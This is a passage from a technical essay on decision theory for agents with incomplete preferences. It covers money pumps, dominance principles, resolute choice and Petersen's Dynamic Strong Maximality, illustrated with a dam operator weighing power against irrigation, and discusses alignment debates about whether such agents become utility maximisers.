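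### Opaque sweetening

The wet and dry seasons example is a one-sided version of opaque sweetening, a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010. In Hare's puzzle, a coin flip determines which of two incomparable prizes each of two gambles pays. The second gamble offers slightly better versions of both prizes but swaps which side of the coin pays which, so however the coin lands, the agent finds the two gambles' results incomparable.

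Stochastic Dominance and Statewise Maximality conflict here. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The alternative policy stochastically dominates the original because both give a one-half chance of B, and the alternative replaces a one-half chance of A− with a one-half chance of A. Statewise Maximality allows an agent not to prefer a gamble if there is no state in which it prefers that gamble's outcome. The operator prefers A to A−, but these come in different seasons, and within each season there is a preferential gap between the two policies' outcomes. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* defends a similar principle under the name Competitiveness.

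Francis and Gustafsson (2025) endorse Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, as does *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). They first answer the argument that an agent may defer to its better-informed self. On that argument, an operator who knew the weather wouldn't prefer the alternative, so perhaps one who doesn't know it needn't either. In their counterexample, one ticket pays A on heads and A− on tails, and another does the reverse. Anyone who has seen the coin land will prefer one ticket to the other, but it is right to be indifferent before the toss.

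Another defence of Statewise Maximality is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, and the alternative never gives the operator an outcome it prefers to the original's. Francis and Gustafsson answer that outcomes matter because of how they do on each thing the agent cares about. The two policies do equally well on irrigation, since each gives 3 units in one season and 1 in the other. On power, the alternative gives 3 and 1, while the original gives 1 and 2.

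They also offer a positive argument. An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it doesn't care which comes with heads and which with tails. Francis and Gustafsson assume that this holds whenever one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect, because then nothing is incomparable. Applied to the dam, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let C be (1,1). A− and B are both at least as good as C on each objective, so the operator is coin-flip indifferent between A− and C, and between C and B.
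2. Place A−, B and C in three equally likely states. Exchanging A− with C, then C with B, then A− with C again has the same effect as exchanging A− with B.
3. Each exchange leaves one state unchanged, and by the Sure-Thing Principle the agent can ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome. So the operator is indifferent to every exchange, and is coin-flip indifferent between A− and B.
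4. The operator therefore doesn't mind moving B from the wet season to the dry one and A− from the dry season to the wet one. Improving A− to A then gives the alternative policy, which the operator must prefer.

Rejecting this conclusion has a drawback. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences makes some preferences intransitive if it includes the principle that an agent shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. Intransitive preferences can expose the agent to further money pumps.

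### When only the average is worse

The example with a left and a right state is harder. An agent that takes (4,4) in both states passes up a policy that yields (10,0) in the left state and (0,10) in the right, for an average of (5,5). Stochastic Dominance doesn't apply because the agent prefers neither of those outcomes to (4,4). Gustafsson's ban on paying for what one could have kept doesn't apply either, because (4,4) isn't a worse version of anything the agent gave up.

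The choice is clearly wrong if an agent must value every gamble at its average, a principle that Lederman (2023) calls Expectationalism in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Lederman contrasts it with the axiom of Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Under this axiom, the agent must not prefer the policy that averages (5,5), so it does nothing wrong by taking (4,4).

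Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* gives two reasons for Negative Dominance. If an agent doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, only its preferences over the prizes could explain a preference for a gamble. It would also be strange for an agent to be stuck choosing among (4,4), (10,0) and (0,10), but to have a clear preference between (4,4) and a coin toss over the other two. The average of a gamble also doesn't show which amounts occur together. A coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) and one between (10,10) and (0,0) both average (5,5), but they are very different gambles.

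The difficulty is that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Independence requires that an agent at least weakly prefer one gamble to another exactly when it would still do so after mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Lederman's proof needs one further assumption, that the agent values a gamble at its average when only one objective varies. This is roughly what it means to be neutral about risk in power alone or irrigation alone. With the dam's objectives, the proof runs as follows:

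1. A fair coin toss between (8,4) and (0,4) varies only in power, so it is as good as (4,4). A toss between (4,8) and (4,0) varies only in irrigation, so it is too.
2. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes with probability 1/4 is also as good as (4,4).
3. Raise (0,4) to (0,8) and (4,0) to (8,0). The agent must prefer the improved lottery to (4,4).
4. Regroup the outcomes. A toss between (8,4) and (8,0) is as good as (8,2), and a toss between (4,8) and (0,8) is as good as (2,8).
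5. So the agent must prefer a coin toss between (8,2) and (2,8) to a sure (4,4), although it prefers neither outcome to (4,4).

Anyone who accepts incomplete preferences of this kind has to give up Negative Dominance, Independence, or risk neutrality within a single objective. Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values salary and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the job to the package even if they had no preference between the job and either possible outcome, but Negative Dominance forbids this combination of preferences.

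Lederman shows that giving up Independence is also consistent. An agent that does so can satisfy both Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance, and can value a gamble at its average whenever it can rank all the prizes. Lederman remains undecided because neither side has explained why the principle it rejects should fail. Lederman also considers the puzzle only weak evidence that rational preferences must be complete.

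The proof covers a coin toss between (8,2) and (2,8), but not automatically one between (10,0) and (0,10), though both average (5,5). Suppose amounts can't fall below zero and the operator's utility is power × irrigation + power + irrigation. This utility rises at a constant rate with either objective when the other is fixed, and maximising its expected value satisfies Independence. It gives 24 to (4,4) and only 10 to each of (10,0) and (0,10), so the operator takes (4,4) in both states. This policy is dominated in expectation even though the operator's preferences are complete.

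If losses of any size are possible, this utility function no longer works, because more power lowers utility once irrigation is below −1. In that case, only weighted sums (plus a constant) are linear in each objective separately and never fall as either rises. Every weighted sum with positive weights favours (5,5) over (4,4).

| Principle | B if wet, A− if dry | (4,4) in both states |
|---|---|---|
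| Expectationalism | ruled out | ruled out |
| Independence | ruled out | ruled out only with neutrality about risk in each objective and unlimited losses |
| Stochastic Dominance | ruled out | no verdict |
| Negative Dominance | no verdict | allowed |
| Statewise Maximality | allowed | allowed |

For a single run, then, taking (4,4) in both states is a loss only by a standard that the user may reasonably reject. This changes if the process runs 100 times independently and only the totals matter. Always taking (4,4) gives (400,400), while the other policy averages (500,500), and its total dominates (400,400) with a probability of about 96%. Negative Dominance no longer rules out preferring the other policy, because the agent prefers some of that policy's possible totals to (400,400).

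## Committing to a whole plan as the remedy

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated policies by letting its past limit what it does next. It can remember the options it has turned down, carry out a plan it chose at the start, or keep replanning while checking each new plan against the alternatives it used to have. Any of these methods keeps the dam operator from ending up with A− in the two-step tree. They give different results in the example with left and right states, where the agent never turns anything down before its only choice.

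### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley's rule forbids choosing an option that one strictly disprefers to an option one has already turned down. An operator who moves on in the two-step tree turns down A. Since the operator prefers A to A−, the rule then forbids A− and leaves only B. The rule permits either taking A or moving on at the first step, so the operator can end with either A or B.

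When rewards arrive along the way, the operator has to compare totals. In the seasonal example, an operator who generates power in spring has turned down (3,1), the total from irrigating in spring and generating in summer. Irrigating in summer would now give a total of (2,1), which (3,1) dominates, so the rule forbids it. So the operator has to remember the reward so far and the nondominated totals that each rejected branch offered.

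Thornley shows that a rule like this can't force the agent to choose an option it likes less than the one the rule forbids, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which options are coming, and it takes its later choices into account. Suppose the agent turns down A and later chooses between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because the agent prefers A to X. If the agent also preferred X to Y, then by transitivity it would prefer A to Y. Both later options would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

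Without foresight, the rule can fail. An operator who moves on expecting B but finds only A− has no permitted option left. The rule also depends only on past choices. In the single-sweetening pump, an agent that keeps A− hasn't yet turned down A, so it has to foresee that accepting B would lead to A.

### Keeping to a plan chosen at the start

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling a sequence of choices. A naive agent picks a plan at every step and may switch plans at the next. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it expects to carry out. A resolute agent, which Edward McClennen described in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), picks a plan at the start and keeps to it.

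In the two-step tree, a resolute operator discards the plan that leads to A− and picks one of the other two. A naive operator may move on intending to get B, then replan at the second state and take A−. A sophisticated operator has trouble predicting the second choice, because neither A− nor B is preferred to the other. Wlodek Rabinowicz's "splitting procedure" (1995) deals with this by solving the tree once for each possibility. If the operator would take A−, the best first choice is A. If the operator would take B, both A and moving on are acceptable. Comparing the solutions leaves A and B. But an operator who moves on must then take B, so this method also relies on memory.

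The usual complaint about resolute choice is that it can require an agent to act against its preferences. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in unknown proportion. The person choosing dislikes unknown odds, and can either bet now or wait for a coin toss:

- The bet available now pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. It also pays a small bonus in every case.
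- After the toss, the person can bet 100 on red with no bonus. Alternatively, they can bet 100 on black (after heads) or yellow (after tails), with twice the bonus.

Waiting and then betting on black or yellow wins in the same cases as betting now and pays a larger bonus, so it dominates betting now. Before the coin lands, the chance of winning is one-third whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Once it has landed, only one of the two colours matters and its odds are unknown, so the person prefers to bet on red. A sophisticated person foresees this and compares betting now with betting on red later. Both have a one-third chance of winning, but only betting now pays a bonus, so the person bets now and ends up with a dominated plan. A resolute person gets the better plan, but only by betting on black or yellow when they would rather bet on red.

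Pareto preferences don't create this conflict, because of the one-way principle. Commitment only stops the operator from switching between options they can't rank, so commitment is much easier to defend here than in the urn example.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's rule lets an agent replan at every step. It builds on a choice rule that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for single decisions. The standard rule, Maximality, permits an option if the agent strictly prefers no available alternative. Bradley thinks this permits too much when preferences are intransitive, and gives the example of a teacher who can only estimate marks:

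| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann ranks above Bob because she is definitely better at maths and not definitely worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is definitely better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. If there is one prize, Maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol. But the teacher considers Carol no better than Bob, who ranks below Ann. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, therefore also rejects any option that the agent regards as equal to a rejected one, and repeats this until it can reject no more, which leaves only Ann.

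Bradley replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, which requires that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict one. When there are finitely many options, Strong Maximality always permits at least one option exactly when this condition holds. If preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality and Maximality permit the same options. Pareto dominance is transitive, so for vector returns "strongly maximal" means nondominated.

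Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends this to sequences of choices. Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) permits a plan at a given point if

(a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point, and

(b) no other such plan was previously more choiceworthy.

At the second state of the two-step tree, A− and B both satisfy (a), so the result depends on which plans count as "such" in (b). These must include A, even though the operator can no longer get it. If only plans that are still available counted, A− would pass, since the operator never preferred B to it. That would contradict Petersen's proof that any plan DSM permits later was acceptable earlier, because "move on, then take A−" was not. DSM therefore forbids A− and permits B, as Thornley's rule does.

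The rule also works in the Precaution Money Pump. Only A and B are nondominated at the start, so the agent refuses A− and A−−. It can then accept B, or refuse B and keep A. It never accepts B− at the last offer, because B was available earlier.

### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no nonforcing money pump works on it either. Petersen's six main results cover agents with different degrees of foresight, in trees with finitely many plans.

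| Proposition | Agent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, using Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | Unexploitable |
| 2 | Naive, using DSM | No uncertainty | A plan is acceptable now exactly when its continuation is acceptable later |
| 3 | Naive, using DSM | Uncertainty, with probabilities that don't depend on plans | Same as 2 |
| 4 | Sophisticated, using Strong Maximality and splitting | Suzumura consistency | May fail to be opportunistic |
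| 5 | Sophisticated, using DSM and splitting | No uncertainty | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, using DSM | Uncertainty of any kind | Same as 2 |

Propositions 3 and 6 also assume that the agent values an uncertain plan at the probability-weighted average of its branches' values, and that its valuation of plans doesn't change as it moves through the tree. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, assumes transitivity and characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for such agents, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

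Proposition 1 holds without foresight, because a forcing money pump would require a strict preference within a cycle of weak ones. It is consistent with the Precaution Money Pump, in which the rule of precaution forces the agent's choices.

Adding a student to Bradley's example shows how backward induction can fail under plain Strong Maximality. Dan has 60–85 in maths and 55–65 in English. Bob ranks above Dan because of English, and Ann ranks above Bob, but Ann and Dan overlap in both subjects. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Dan now, or wait and choose between Ann and Bob. The teacher would choose Ann later, so the choice now is between Dan and Ann. Neither ranks above the other, so the teacher may pick Dan, even though Bob was available and ranks above Dan. Backward induction eliminates Bob before comparing him with Dan. Under DSM, the teacher considers all three from the start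 and rejects Dan.

This can't happen with Pareto dominance. By the one-way principle, any plan that is nondominated from the start is never eliminated in a later comparison, so the plans it dominates are still ruled out.

The condition on probabilities in Proposition 3 excludes cases in which someone predicts the agent's behaviour. Suppose a regulator will release extra water only if it predicts that the operator will use all of it for irrigation, which would return (0,4). Without the release, the return is (0,1). Once the water arrives, the operator could divert some of it through a turbine and get (1,4). The regulator foresees that a naive operator would do this and releases nothing, so the operator gets (0,1), which (0,4) dominates.

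Proposition 6 covers such cases, but only for plans that the agent can expect to carry out. A sophisticated operator foresees the diversion and also gets (0,1). Only a resolute operator gets (0,4), by passing up (1,4) after the water has arrived. So the claim that commitment never requires a dispreferred act depends on the transitions being ordinary, meaning that their probabilities don't change with the agent's later plans.

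### When nothing was turned down

In the (5,5) case, chance takes the agent to a left state, which offers (10,0) or (4,4), or to a right state, which offers (0,10) or (4,4). Thornley's rule has no effect there because the agent had only one action at the start. It reaches either state without having turned anything down, so it may take (4,4) in both. The rule would work if the two states came one after the other. An agent that took (4,4) on the left would then have turned down a total of (10,10), so it couldn't take (4,4) again for a total of (8,8).

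A resolute agent avoids the problem. It compares the four plans at the start, rejects the one that averages (4,4), and remembers which of the other three it picked.

Whether DSM excludes the dominated policy depends on what the agent remembers. At the start, clause (a) rules out the plan to take (4,4) in both states. But suppose the agent replans when it reaches the left state. Taking (4,4) there satisfies (a), because (10,0) doesn't dominate it. It also satisfies (b), as part of the plan that takes (0,10) on the right, which averages (2,7) and was acceptable at the start. Taking (4,4) on the right is likewise allowed, as part of the plan that takes (10,0) on the left and averages (7,2). An agent that replans can therefore satisfy DSM in each state and still follow the dominated policy.

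Taking (4,4) on the left is part of two plans, only one of which was acceptable at the start, so no test of that action alone can match the initial evaluation of both plans. Proposition 3 holds here only if a plan still includes its instructions for the right-hand state when the agent is on the left. To benefit from the proposition, the agent must either choose one plan before chance selects the state and remember it, or work out the plan again from the start in each state, always breaking ties the same way.

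Jaffray describes the same problem in general terms. Under "justifiable choice", an agent takes only actions that belong to at least one undominated plan. This prevents money pumps and keeps the agent from paying to avoid information, but the resulting plan can still be dominated, because the actions it takes in different branches may belong to different undominated plans.

| Method | What the agent remembers | What it computes | Two-step tree | (5,5) case |
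|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley's rule | Totals it turned down, and reward so far | Its later options, before each choice | A or B | May take (4,4) in both states |
| Resolute choice | Its plan | All plans, once | A or B | Avoids the dominated policy |
| DSM, replanning freely | Its earlier alternatives | Remaining plans, at every step | A or B | May take (4,4) in both states |
| DSM, keeping one plan | Its plan and its earlier alternatives | Remaining plans, at every step | A or B | Avoids the dominated policy |

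The last column assumes that the agent prefers an average of (5,5) to one of (4,4). Petersen represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions and evaluates each plan by its expected utility under each function, so one function for power and one for irrigation produce this preference. An agent that follows Negative Dominance, as in the kind of theory Lederman wants to explore, lacks this preference, so none of these methods would stop it from taking (4,4) in both states.

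### A compromise among successive selves

McClennen presented resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. Jaffray takes up this idea and treats the agent as a series of selves, each of which controls one decision and cares only about what follows it. Simply obeying the original plan amounts to a dictatorship by the first self. Justifiable choice requires too little cooperation to rule out dominated plans, so Jaffray proposes a procedure that gives the later selves some say. Jaffray's version puts weights on events. With the weights on the dam's two objectives instead, it works as follows in the (5,5) case:

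1. Pick several sets of positive weights and find the best plan for each by ordinary backward induction. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the first objective give the plans that average (2,7), (5,5) and (7,2).
2. Let each later self pick its favourite among the continuations in these plans. If both judge an outcome by its lower number, both pick (4,4).
3. Let the first self choose among complete plans from step 1 that contain one of these favourites. It can grant (4,4) to the left-hand self, for an average of (2,7), or to the right-hand self, for an average of (7,2), but not to both.

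The procedure always produces an undominated plan because the first self never combines pieces of different plans. Here the procedure drops the (5,5) plan because neither later self favours the part it would carry out.

Jaffray doubts that every self would accept a sacrifice of any size, and so adds a limit on how much each will give up. In this example, one self has to accept a pair whose lower number is 0 instead of 4, so the procedure fails if neither will give up more than 3. Selves with plain Pareto preferences would give up nothing by accepting (10,0) or (0,10), since they don't prefer (4,4) to either. Like any method based on weighted sums, the procedure can't find nondominated plans such as the balanced (1.8, 1.8).

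### Should the past matter?

The main objection to all of these remedies is that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. The classic source is Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). Hammond holds that only consequences should guide a choice, and that an agent can no longer affect the consequences of branches it has left behind.

Jaffray distinguishes dynamic consistency from separability. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at every point, it still considers continuing with its original plan best. Its choices are separable if what it considers best in one part of the tree doesn't depend on the rest. Expected utility maximisation satisfies both, which is why backward induction works for it. An operator who avoids A− by remembering A gives up separability. If A− and B were the only options from the start, the operator could take either, but after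 turning down A the operator must take B.

Suppose two operators with the same preferences are both at the second state, but one turned down A to get there and the other started there. Thornley's rule forbids the first operator from choosing A− but allows the second to choose it, although both can bring about the same outcomes. A defender of separability will ask what makes A− worse for the first operator.

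One answer is that A− is no worse as an outcome, but taking it completes a worse policy. Only the first operator could have had (3,1). This answer is convincing if policies are the right thing to evaluate, as they are for a designer who compares value vectors from the start. But it conflicts with Gustafsson's principle of separability, which makes A irrelevant once it is no longer available. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists resolute planning among the influential objections to money pumps and devotes a section to arguing against it.

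Another answer is that an agent with a preferential gap needs something besides its preferences to settle the choice, and its history can do this without overriding any preference. *Choices without preferences* (2025) takes a similar approach to decisions with incomplete preferences, and uses it to help explain the sunk cost effect and people's tendency to keep what they have, both of which psychologists usually count as errors.

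However, this second answer shows only that the operator *may* use history to break the tie. Gustafsson's argument starts from the premise that the operator may also take A−. To block the argument, one has to say that taking A− after turning down A is irrational, and so reject separability. The comparison with sunk costs is no reason to keep separability here, since the operator doesn't prefer A− to B. But if separability seems obvious in its own right, the money-pump argument still works. A designer can build an agent that remembers its plan and avoids the loss without resolving this question.

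### Unforeseen options

A fixed plan has no instructions for options the operator didn't know about. Suppose the operator chose B over A and is then unexpectedly offered a swap for B. If the new option is (1,4), an operator who sticks to the old plan misses an improvement, while Thornley's rule lets the operator accept it. If the new option is A−, Thornley's rule forbids the swap because the operator turned down A.

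Petersen handles these cases with an extended rule, Global-DSM. The agent attaches the newly discovered part of the tree to the original one and rejects anything worse than what it could have had. In these cases, Global-DSM gives the same results as Thornley's rule. In the second case, the agent must keep B even though it has no preference between B and A−. This requirement is one source of the worry about trammelling.

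Some losses are unavoidable. An agent might take A− over B because it doesn't know that it could later exchange B for A. Petersen points out that complete preferences don't prevent this kind of mistake. An agent that puts a weight of exactly 2/3 on power, for example, is indifferent between A− and B and could make the same choice.

### New information about what matters

Commitment can also be a disadvantage if the agent expects to learn how to compare its objectives. Suppose market prices will set the weight on power at either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the operator of the two-step tree will learn the weight before making the second choice.

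| Plan | Score if the weight is 0.8 | Score if the weight is 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Move on, then take B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Move on, then take A− if the weight is 0.8 and B if it is 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The best plan ends with A− half the time. In those cases, the operator gives up a unit of power to be able to wait for the prices. Thornley's rule makes this plan impossible because, if the weight turns out to be 0.8, the operator prefers A to both A− and B, so the rule forbids both. A resolute operator can carry out the plan, since a plan may specify different actions for different prices. DSM also permits it if the operator treats the price as one more uncertain fact and compares whole plans. Neither method helps if the operator commits to A or B before realising that the prices will be informative.

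Economists have linked incomplete preferences to the value of waiting. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* assumes that a person is indecisive between two options exactly when they would strictly prefer to postpone the choice. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, find that an agent that can only partly rank its future decisions must value flexibility if it wants to be consistent over time. Flexibility matters most when the agent can't rank its options because it lacks information, such as the price of pollution credits. The agent has less to gain by waiting if the objectives are incomparable in themselves.

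### Errors in the model

An agent may still get a dominated return if it picks a good plan for a decision tree other than the one it faces. John Wentworth has objected that small trees leave out most of the trades a real agent could meet. Petersen replies that the proofs hold for trees of any size, and that DSM ensures the agent couldn't have done better given its knowledge and values. Any remaining mistakes come from the agent's beliefs, and Petersen argues that an agent with complete preferences would make mistakes in the same situations.

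The (5,5) case is an exception. Let p be the probability of the left state. Taking (10,0) on the left and (0,10) on the right averages (10p, 10 − 10p), which dominates (4,4) only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that believes p is 0.9 finds all four plans nondominated, and may commit to taking (4,4) in both states. If p is really 0.5, its policy is dominated. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 on each objective takes (10,0) on the left and (0,10) on the right whatever it believes about p, and this policy is nondominated for every p. Unlike an agent with fixed weights, an agent with incomplete preferences has to coordinate its choices across branches, so it needs accurate probabilities.

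### The cost of planning

Resolute choice in its simplest form compares every plan at the start. If each of five stages offers two actions, and each action has two possible results, there are more than two billion plans. As *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* notes, listing every plan isn't feasible for larger trees, but backward induction can discard many of them early. With Pareto dominance, this never discards a nondominated plan, though the sets of nondominated returns can still grow very large.

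Carrying out a plan takes much less work than finding one. In the five-stage example, a complete plan specifies only 31 actions, one for each situation it can lead to. The tracking algorithms in reinforcement learning store even less at a time, since an agent following a target vector or a chain of links needs only the current target or link and the tables it has already learned.

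## Whether commitment turns the agent into a utility maximiser

An operator who keeps to a nondominated plan never ends up with A−, and neither does one who puts fixed weights on power and irrigation. Some writers on AI alignment conclude that the first operator has in effect become the second, or soon would, and that incomplete preferences therefore can't last in a capable agent. Whether they are right depends on what "utility maximiser" means. The term could describe an agent whose plan fits some set of weights, an agent for which one set of weights fits everything it does, or an agent with a complete ranking from which an observer could predict its choices.

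### The weights behind a committed plan

As Qiu and colleagues showed, every nondominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives if policies may randomise and the user judges them by their averages. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a version of this result from the shape of the attainable set:

1. An agent can choose between two policies at random at the start and keep to the result. Its average return then lies on the straight line between the two policies' returns, so the attainable vectors form a convex set.
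2. If a policy is nondominated, no attainable vector is better than its return on every objective. The vectors that would be better on every objective also form a convex set, and the two sets don't overlap.
3. A straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) can therefore separate them. Its slope gives the weights, and no attainable vector has a higher weighted sum than the policy's return.

In the two-step tree, taking A is consistent with any weight on power of at least 1/2, so committing to A narrows the range of weights but doesn't determine a single weight.

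The weights also depend on the decision problem. Suppose the operator chooses B = (1,3) over A = (3,1) on Monday, which requires a weight of at most 1/2 on power. On Tuesday the operator chooses (3,1) over (2,3), which requires a weight of at least 2/3. Neither choice is dominated, but no single weight fits both. If the two days are separate problems, the operator has made no mistake. If only the total counts, the operator has (4,4), and reversing both choices would have given (5,4). An operator who planned the two days together would have rejected this pair of choices. A plan that covers more choices therefore requires one set of weights to fit more of them.

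Deterministic policies are an exception, because no weights select the compromise (1.8, 1.8) over both A and B. But this matters less when the choice is repeated. Suppose the operator chooses among A, B and the compromise every month, and only the total counts. Taking the compromise twice gives (3.6, 3.6), while taking A once and B once gives (4, 4), the same total that a fair coin toss between them each month would give in expectation. A nondominated plan can therefore include the compromise at most once, however many months it covers.

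An agent that satisfies Lederman's Negative Dominance doesn't always judge policies by their averages, so it can knowingly follow one that no weights fit.

### A committee that could gain by giving up vetoes

The existence of weights doesn't show that an agent has any reason to adopt them. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it does. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a complete utility function and can veto any change. Their example is a committee of two, themselves, sharing a pizza:

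| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to swap John and David's current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. This has the same structure as the single-sweetening money pump, with mushroom as A−, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A.

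Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 60% and pepperoni 20%. They then get one offer to swap, for anchovy if they hold mushroom or for pepperoni if they hold anchovy.

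| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up the veto, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.6 |

David would refuse the simple contract because it replaces too much anchovy with pepperoni. The randomised contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 60% and shifts all of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain.

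Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent with a preferential gap, which they call strong incompleteness. They argue that such an agent can always gain by randomly completing its preferences. If an agent has no such gap, its preferences already fit a utility function that gives equal value to options it doesn't rank. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no incentive to change.

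The argument relies on several assumptions, many of which the post acknowledges:

- Members veto any swap that makes their current pizza worse by their own lights, even if a better offer will follow.
- They look ahead when they sign the contract, although they don't when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia". They suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could do the looking ahead.
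- Members agree on how likely each offer is.
- Each swap in the contract has some chance of coming up. Otherwise the contract may make no difference, and the members are indifferent to it.
- Members judge lotteries by expected utility, can randomise, and can make binding agreements without cost or a breakdown in bargaining.
- Replacing mushroom with pepperoni does no harm later. It could if many people were offering sausage for mushroom. Members would then have to value each pizza by what it could lead to, and those values would change over time, so the contract might have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

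Thornley's main objection, in a comment on the post, is that an agent could replace the vetoes with what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades whose result is dominated by that of another available sequence, and chooses freely among the rest. If the agent knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow, it swaps mushroom for anchovy without a contract, so a contract wouldn't improve the outcome. If it doesn't know, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't notice a loss that would give it a reason to change its preferences.

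Wentworth objected that real agents often don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that such agents can assign probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting lotteries.

A designer might still want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but this doesn't always help. Thornley describes two decision trees that the agent is equally likely to face. In the first, an agent that chooses B over A can then swap B for an improved A. In the second, an agent that chooses A can then swap it for an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p in either tree, its chance of missing an improvement is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for every p. If the first tree instead has probability 0.6, always choosing B lowers the chance to 0.4, and only foresight could lower it further.

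Wentworth also pointed out that the agent in Thornley's examples is merely indifferent between keeping its preferences incomplete and completing them. Thornley accepted that this indifference is a problem for anyone who wants the agent's preferences to stay incomplete. So an agent that plans well has no incentive to complete its preferences, but it may have no incentive to keep them incomplete either.

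An agent may have other reasons to act as if it had a complete ranking. In Gossner and Kuzmics's *Preferences under Ignorance*, a person makes many choices before learning what any option is worth, and can then take an outside option instead. They prove that the best rule is to choose as if one had strict preferences over everything. A small example suggests why. Suppose X and Y are each worth 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the person chooses between them twice, then can take 0 instead of the total. Choosing X both times yields 2 or −2, and replacing the loss with 0 makes the average 1. Choosing each once yields 2 only a quarter of the time, for an average of 1/2. Consistency helps because the person can escape a bad result. But this reason depends on missing information, so it doesn't apply to an agent that knows what its options are worth and still can't rank them.

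### Trammelling

The worry about trammelling is that, even without a contract, an agent might complete its preferences by making choices. Wentworth suggested that an agent following the Caprice Rule adds a preference each time it has to choose between options it doesn't rank. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences could move towards completeness, but said they would get there only after a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

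Petersen's defence of DSM starts from Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the ones they require and the one it actually makes. Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of permitted options. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows its decision tree, including the probabilities of chance events, because the agent chooses among whole plans and DSM lets it carry out any plan that was permissible at the start. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, its choice is predictable, but it hasn't come to prefer hay to water.

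Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth thinks that, for someone who wants to control an agent, its actual behaviour matters more than what it was once permitted to do.

Repeated choices from the same three options favour Petersen. Suppose the operator chooses from {A, A−, B} ten times and only the total matters. Of the 59,049 possible sequences, the 1,024 that never include A− are nondominated. DSM therefore lets an operator who has chosen B nine times choose A on the tenth. But a weight of exactly 1/2 on power fits all 1,024 sequences, so an observer who sees only these choices can't distinguish the operator from one who is indifferent between A and B.

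Changing the second menu separates the two. Suppose the operator chooses once from {A, A−, B} and then once from {A−, B}. Every plan that starts with A− is dominated, which leaves four:

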